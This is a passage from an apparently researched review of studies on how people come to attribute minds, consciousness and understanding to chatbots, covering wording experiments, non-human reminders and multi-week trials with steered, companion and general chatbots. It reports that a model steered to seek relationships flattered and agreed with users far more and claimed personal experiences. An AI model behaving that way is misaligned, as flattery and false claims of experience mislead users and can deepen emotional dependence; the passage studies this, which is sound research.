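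The researchers measured 13 opinions, such as who was to blame when AI caused harm and whether AI would replace doctors. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined both subjects, the evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings for 12 of the 13 opinions and was inconclusive for the other. By contrast, people who read about the dangers of AI became more negative about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing.

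Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. For texts about language models, the data were about 18 times more likely if human-like wording in the text had no effect on how human-like participants' own descriptions became than if it had one. The descriptions come closer to measuring mind attribution than the opinion questions do, but people can write that a chatbot "thinks" without believing it.

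These results do not necessarily conflict with the effect of Chen and colleagues' companion video, because the video made new claims about language models, while both wording experiments tried to keep the content the same. The claims people hear about a system may affect their beliefs more than whether a sentence uses "know" or "process".

Supporters of plainer language can reasonably answer that an hour's experiment can't test what would happen if newspapers, companies and teachers all changed their vocabulary for ten years. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, in Tech Policy Press, stresses that people learn ways of speaking from each other and that a new one may feel awkward at first. Glessmer's *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"* lists some replacements that Inie and two co-authors recommend, including "image labeling" for "image recognition"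 and "output" for "answer".

Some replacement terms would be harder to use than others. "Output" is clear enough, but without a word like "refused", a user may struggle to ask why a chatbot turned down a request. On Dennett's account, people will keep talking about what a system wants as long as this helps them predict what it does, whatever vocabulary its makers prefer.

### When trust and mind attribution come apart

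Researchers often measure trust because designers and regulators care about it, then discuss the result as if it also showed how people see the system. The experiments suggest measuring the two separately.

| What differed | How human or minded the system seemed | Trust or perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Speech added to text | Higher | Higher accuracy |
| "I" instead of "the system" | No across-the-board effect | Higher accuracy in one context in 2024; no across-the-board effect in 2026 |
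| Warmth and cognitive empathy | Predicted a change | Predicted a change |
| Competence | Did not predict a change | Predicted a change |
| Human-like behaviour in iCub | More mental descriptions | Not tested |
| Human-like product descriptions | Not tested | No overall difference |

The clearest reason not to treat trust as a sign that people attribute a mind to a system is that they may trust it because it is competent. Trust can also fall for reasons unrelated to minds, as it did among Facebook users who worried that they were missing their friends' posts.

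How much people like a robot is also a poor measure of what they believe about its mind. Repeatedly reminding children of what the robot Nao lacked had no detectable effect on how close they felt to it, so measuring closeness alone would have missed the effect the reminders did have.

### The case for exposing the machinery

*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) argues that current interfaces reinforce the human metaphor too strongly, and proposes a range of other metaphors for language models. A chat window suggests a partner who takes turns, even before the model has written anything. An interface that looked more like a control panel might let users see which documents a reply drew on, adjust how much replies vary or compare several drafts. People could then reason about the model from something other than their knowledge of human beings.

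FeedVis gives this approach some support, because people learned something they hadn't discovered in years of use, and many later said they had acted on it. Eslami and colleagues argue that such displays can also give users a sense of influence over an algorithm. But they doubt it would be meaningful to teach people about every factor, since Facebook's feed used close to 100,000 of them. A language model has far more weights than that, and users would learn nothing useful from seeing them.

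*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that comparing AI to a library or a machine also introduces assumptions. The library comparison suggests that every answer already exists and only needs to be found, which would encourage the folk theory that ChatGPT looks everything up. An interface can replace a belief about minds with a different mistaken belief, and researchers who asked only about minds would count this as a success.

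### The case against reminders

A simpler approach is to have the chatbot regularly state that it is not human, as some policies now require. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders may not work and could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Laestadius as saying it would be a mistake to assume reminders will greatly reduce risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot.

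These users already know they are talking to an AI, so the reminder doesn't correct a mistake. It also doesn't address whether an AI can understand or feel, which may be the question they care about. A person can fully accept the statement "I am an AI" and still believe that the AI is fond of them. Peters distinguishes pretence from belief, and a reminder could fail in either case. It would interrupt someone who was pretending without telling them anything new, and someone with a fixed delusion might reinterpret the reminder to fit the delusion.

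People who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely could feel more alone when reminded that it isn't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* also reports a more serious concern, that a reminder might strengthen a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. Campos-Castillo says this wish appeared in the last message of a young person who died by suicide. A single case can't show that a reminder caused the wish or would have made it worse, but it is a reason to test reminders on distressed users very carefully.

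Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the risk of a reminder probably depends on the subject of the conversation and may be lower when the exchange is less emotional. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. The reminders about Nao changed children's answers, but an adult in the room delivered them. A line of text above a chat window might have less effect, especially once users learn to ignore it.

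## Experiments that follow people from a first conversation to weeks of use

The conversation below a reminder in a chat window can also influence what users believe, and regular users have many conversations. Surveys found that people who use companion chatbots tend to see ChatGPT as more conscious, but couldn't show whether the use or the belief came first. Researchers can learn more from experiments in which they decide who talks to a chatbot, for how many weeks, and how the chatbot behaves.

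### First conversations

In *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026) report four experiments on how brief exposure to a chatbot affects how much mind people attribute to it. Some participants read short examples of replies from models such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude, and others talked to a chatbot. Exposure raised ratings of agency and, in some cases, of experience. One of the researchers describes the work in a Psychology Today column, which QOSHE republished as *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026).

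A higher agency rating may only mean that people learned what the chatbot can do. Someone who sees ChatGPT plan a week's meals for the first time has good reason to rate its ability to plan more highly. This was especially likely when the research began, because many people had never seen such replies. An early version, *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT*, dates from March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. A rise in experience ratings is harder to explain this way, because a well-planned menu isn't evidence of feelings.

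Reading examples sometimes raised attribution of mind more than a live conversation did. Many of the people who talked to a chatbot asked it factual questions, as they would a search engine, while the examples showed humour and creativity. What people see a chatbot do may therefore matter more than whether they take part, so an advertisement or a friend's screenshot could affect someone's beliefs more than their own first use of the system.

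In an earlier study by the same team, *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), participants rated their own agency and experience before and after reading a language model's responses. Afterwards they rated both more highly, but considered both less unique to humans. Some may have come to think that language models share these capacities. But people can also decide that feeling isn't uniquely human by thinking of animals such as dogs, so the result is only indirect evidence of what they believe about AI.

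Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, studied 220 participants in April 2023, when many people still had little or no experience of chatbots. They compared people who had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 with people who had none. Those who had the conversation feared the chatbot less and enjoyed it more, but were also more critical and realistic about its abilities. A live conversation can reveal weaknesses that would not appear in chosen examples.

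The conversation had little effect on how people felt about other AI. It reduced fear of AI in familiar, concrete areas such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and hope about what AI could do for society stayed the same. Schmidt and colleagues therefore describe the change as local rather than global. This gives some reason to doubt that a belief about one chatbot's mind would transfer to AI in general after a single conversation, although the evidence concerns fear and hope rather than beliefs about AI minds.

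### A model with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on repeated use, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied the strength of a language model's relationship-seeking behavior, and 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to it for four weeks.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers to compute the next token. Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. From these they calculated a steering vector, a list of numbers to add at one layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the vector made warm, personal replies more likely, and subtracting it made cold, formal replies more likely. They produced five versions of the model by adding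 all of the vector, adding half, leaving it out, subtracting half, or subtracting all of it.

The warmest version joked, expressed emotion, talked about itself, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed an interest in the user. The researchers steered the model rather than giving it written instructions, because users can override instructions. When simulated users told the model to act more like a tool, or more like a close friend, its manner changed by about four points on a ten-point scale if it had written instructions, and by less than a quarter of a point if it was steered.

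Steering the model to be warmer also made it agree with users more readily. Its average score on tests of flattery and excessive agreement rose from 37% at the least warm setting tested to 89% at the warmest, though both settings were slightly more extreme than those participants encountered. People may feel understood by a model because it agrees with them, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

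Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and gave half of them a model that could draw on summaries of earlier conversations. These were the average differences between people who had a relationship-seeking version and people who had a relationship-avoiding one, on scales from 0 to 100:

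| What participants reported | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
| AI assistants are conscious and can feel | +4.9 |
| This AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| This AI understands me | +10.3 |
| I feel sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 |

Warmth affected how conscious AI seemed to participants about twice as much as it affected their belief about whether AI is conscious. Most participants still believed that it is not. Answers to the two questions were only weakly related (correlations of about 0.3).

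The belief score combines answers to five questions: whether AI assistants are conscious, whether AI can feel emotions, whether assistants are aware of their own existence, whether insults hurt them and whether thanks please them. The 4.9 points therefore mostly concern beliefs about experience, and none of the questions covers planning or deciding.

Kirk and colleagues interpret the result as a change in beliefs about AI generally, because the questions referred to "AI assistants" rather than the model in the experiment. This would be a form of transfer. But people who have just spent a month talking to one assistant probably have it in mind when they answer. Asking about a named system they had not used in the study, such as Alexa, would be a stricter test.

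Because Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, the difference between the groups is good evidence that the model's manner affected belief. But participants answered the consciousness questions only in the final session, so the experiment can't show whether the warm versions raised belief, the cold ones lowered it, or both. It also can't show whether four weeks with an ordinary chatbot makes people more likely to believe in AI minds than four weeks without one, because it didn't randomly assign anyone to go without a chatbot.

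Memory and subject matter also affected the impression of consciousness. It was 4.5 points higher among people whose model could draw on earlier conversations, and 5.4 points higher among those who discussed emotional topics.

Warmth even made people think a model remembered them when it didn't. Among participants whose model had no access to earlier conversations, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it considerably more personalised, by 13 points.

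### What changed from week to week

At the end of every week, participants rated how well the model understood them. The score combined how connected they felt to the AI, how aware they felt it was of their thoughts and feelings, and how much they felt it really understood them. The last two come close to mind attribution, so this score is the trial's closest approximation to a weekly measure of it.

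Participants' sense of being understood fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and slightly faster with warmer models. This fits the idea that people rely less on what they know about humans as they get to know a system. A person who hears "that sounds really hard" for the fifteenth time may notice that the reply doesn't depend much on what they said. But a participant could also feel less understood by a repetitive friend without doubting that the friend had a mind.

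Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose over the same period, by 1.9 points a week. Most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access to the model, so it may reflect that loss more than steadily growing attachment. It also isn't clear evidence that participants attributed a mind to the model, since people feel sad when a television series ends.

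Participants found a warm manner less appealing over time, an example of *habituation*, in which a response weakens as its cause becomes familiar. In the first session, they rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm models less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. Helpfulness ratings did not differ detectably between the two kinds of model.

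Other views were more stable. Whether people saw the model as a friend or a tool had largely settled by the end of the first week. The effect on belief in consciousness was still present in the fourth week, when the model had lost much of its appeal. But this effect was measured only once, so it may have been larger earlier, and we can't tell whether it was growing or shrinking.

Participants preferred the moderately relationship-seeking version to the strongest one, which seems to have put some of them off. But belief in AI consciousness tended to keep rising as the chatbot became more relationship-seeking. A company that adjusted its chatbot until users liked it best would therefore not necessarily end up with the version that most increases belief in its consciousness. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 on how relationship-seeking they were.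 The typical 2025 model fell about halfway between the unsteered version and the one participants liked best.

At the end, the researchers told participants that they would shut down the servers and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. Nass and Moon would expect some people to do this out of habit. However, the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people in a parallel study who had talked to the model only once, which suggests that habitual politeness was not the only reason. People who had completed twenty sessions may also simply have wanted to finish properly.

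On average, people with warm models were not detectably more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who did so, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% for the other versions. The researchers would have missed the effect on belief that the questionnaires showed if they had measured only goodbyes.

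### One conversation, a month later

The parallel study had 1,506 participants from the same pool. Each had one session with one of the five versions of the model and no further contact with it, and about 87% returned for a survey roughly a month later. Those who had talked to a relationship-seeking version scored 0.9 points higher on belief in AI consciousness than those who had talked to a relationship-avoiding one, but Kirk and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from zero.

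The reported p value (0.403) implies a standard error of about one point and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 3 points. A difference as large as the 4.9 points in the four-week trial is therefore unlikely, but a small lasting effect is possible.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated conversations before their beliefs about AI in general change. But the model's manner may have affected these participants' beliefs at first, with the effect fading within the month. The researchers couldn't have detected this because they didn't ask these participants about consciousness on the day of the conversation. People in the four-week trial answered in the same session as their last regular conversation, without a month's delay.

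Researchers could help decide between these explanations by asking some people about consciousness immediately after a single conversation, and others a month after the last of twenty. If the difference appeared after one conversation, repetition would not be necessary to produce it, though it might still help to preserve it. If the difference had disappeared a month after twenty conversations, the four-week result would be a temporary effect too. The experiments by Jacobs and colleagues make an immediate effect plausible, but they compared people's views with and without exposure to a chatbot, not their views of warm and cold chatbots. They also found the clearest change in agency, which the belief score doesn't cover.

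### Replika and word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or, in a control group without a chatbot, to play word games such as Wordle. Both groups were asked to do this for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated Replika or the games on 22 items about experience, agency, consciousness and likeness to a human. The 155 people who finished did their task on more than six days a week on average and sent in screenshots as proof.

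Players attributed some mind to the word games. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that players may have treated a game as an opponent. A few of the questions also partly apply to a game, since a game that records past scores "remembers" in a loose sense.

The trial was well suited to testing whether mind attribution grows with use, but Guingrich and Graziano looked mainly at which participants attributed more mind to the chatbot. They compared the two groups over time on loneliness, social health, the wish for company and the effect on relationships, but not on mind attribution. They also couldn't ask about Replika's mind in the same way on the first day, because participants had not yet used it.

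On that first day, before anyone knew which task they would get, participants rated how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment. People who wanted these things more attributed more mind to Replika, with a correlation of 0.40. Among those who played word games, the correlation with the mind they saw in the games was only 0.07. Participants gave their ratings before the tasks, so the result for Replika can't have arisen because using it made people want company. The weak correlation for word games suggests that people who want company don't see minds in everything, but with fewer than 80 people in each group, the difference between the two correlations is uncertain.

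Loneliness, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict how much mind people attributed to Replika (0.03). This qualifies the theory that lonely people anthropomorphize more. Someone can be lonely without wanting company, or strongly want company despite having plenty of friends. People who credited AI with more agency on day 1 also tended to attribute more mind to Replika, so some of what looks like a response to the chatbot existed before they used it.

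Using Replika may have temporarily strengthened people's wish for company. The Replika group reported a stronger wish than the word-game group on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. If wanting company leads people to see a mind in a chatbot, and chatting makes them want company, the two effects could reinforce each other, at least for the first two weeks. The researchers didn't test this loop directly.

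Four weeks after the trial, 133 participants answered another survey. Only 22% of the Replika group had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. The survey covered social needs and continued use, but not mind attribution. This was a missed opportunity to learn whether the 51 people who had stopped using Replika after using it almost daily still saw as much of a mind in it.

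### Trials of ordinary chatbots

In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), 52 students in Singapore spent five days talking to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as a friend and five days writing a journal, in random order. They found AI more empathetic and more lifelike after the conversations than after the journal writing. Their general attitudes to AI and their ratings on a separate scale of anthropomorphism did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

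The researchers suggest that users may see chatbots as a separate kind of living thing, without seeing them as human. But a sample of 52 could easily miss a modest difference in anthropomorphism. The researchers did not survey participants before the first week, so the result compares two activities and doesn't measure change from a starting point.

The design includes a small, accidental test of whether impressions last. The 27 students who talked to ChatGPT in the first week filled in their second survey a week after their last assigned conversation. If their impression of ChatGPT lasted that long, it would have raised their ratings after journaling and made the difference between the two weeks look smaller than it was. Comparing these students with those who chatted in the second week could show whether this happened, though with such small groups the comparison could detect only a large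 effect.

In a much larger trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025) asked people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The trial had no group without a chatbot.

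The trial mainly studied loneliness and dependence. Participants reported their perceptions of the chatbot only once, at the end, including whether they thought it was affected by their emotions and shared them. This is a form of mind attribution, and people who reported more of it were slightly more dependent on the chatbot. But a single measurement can't show whether four weeks of use produced this perception. People who became dependent for other reasons may have come to believe that the chatbot shared their feelings.

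Fang and colleagues used software to search more than 300,000 messages for ones in which users attributed human qualities to the chatbot or wished that it had feelings. They compared averages for text and voice over the whole study. Daily counts of these messages would have shown whether people began to treat the chatbot more like a person as the study went on.

Users disclosed more about themselves in text conversations than in spoken ones, and the text conversations contained more emotional exchanges. This is surprising because adding speech to a text reply makes a system seem more human. Typing may feel more private, particularly in a shared home.

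*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), a five-week Microsoft study, came closer to comparing social use with ordinary use. The researchers encouraged 89 participants to spend at least ten minutes a day talking to Copilot, Gemini, Pi or ChatGPT about social and emotional matters, and told another 60 to use AI and the internet as usual. In the first group, attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points and perceived AI empathy by 26.

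These figures appear to be changes relative to the starting score, so someone who went from 2 to 2.7 on the five-point attachment scale would have increased by about a third. Chandra and colleagues also told the active group to have conversations of a kind that invites attachment, and its members could probably guess the purpose of the weekly question about feeling attached.

Perceived empathy rose in the Microsoft study, but felt understanding fell in the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues. The timing of the first measurement may explain part of the difference. The Microsoft team compared later answers with those from the start of the study, while participants in the UK trial first rated the model's understanding after a week of conversations. If people quickly come to feel understood and then slowly lose some of that feeling, the Microsoft study would show mostly the rise and the UK trial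 only the decline. The Microsoft participants also used commercial chatbots, which may have offered more varied conversation than the steered Llama model in the UK trial.

People seem to have lost interest in an older chatbot sooner. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study in which 118 people had seven short conversations with Mitsuku, a social chatbot, over three weeks. They liked it less and told it less about themselves over time, and at the end they did not regard it as a friend. In a 12-week study of 28 new Replika users, relationships formed gradually. But those users had chosen Replika themselves, whereas researchers had told the Mitsuku participants to get to know the chatbot.

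### After the conversations stop

A belief that is present in the fourth week of daily use has survived repetition, but it has not yet survived the end of use. Most of these trials asked about the AI's mind while the conversations continued or on the last day:

| Trial | Assigned use | Comparison | Questions about the AI's mind or understanding | Asked after use ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Llama-3.1-70B every weekday | Warmer and colder versions | Understanding every week, consciousness in the last session | No |
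| Kirk and colleagues, one conversation | Llama-3.1-70B once | Warmer and colder versions | Consciousness, about a month later | Yes, but not before |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika daily for 21 days | Word games | Days 7, 14 and 21 | No |
| *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* | GPT-4o for five days | Journaling | End of each week | A week later, for those who chatted first |
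| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o daily for 28 days | Text or voice, and different topics | Once, at the end | No |
| Chandra and colleagues | One of four chatbots for five weeks | AI use as usual | During the five weeks | No |

None of the trials that lasted three weeks or more measured mind attribution again after people stopped using the AI. Longer follow-ups of this kind seem rare. The 12-week Replika study lasted longest, but it followed people while they used the app, so it is evidence about continued use.

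Researchers who want to fill the gap will have trouble finding people who stop using chatbots altogether. In the UK trial, a third of participants had used AI for company, conversation or emotional support in the year before it began, and most of them had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Such people may switch to another chatbot within a day of losing access to the study's. If they still believed in AI minds three months later, the belief might have lasted, or the second chatbot might have renewed it. Researchers would need to record which chatbots participants had used in the meantime, and ask separately about the study's chatbot and the one they were using now.
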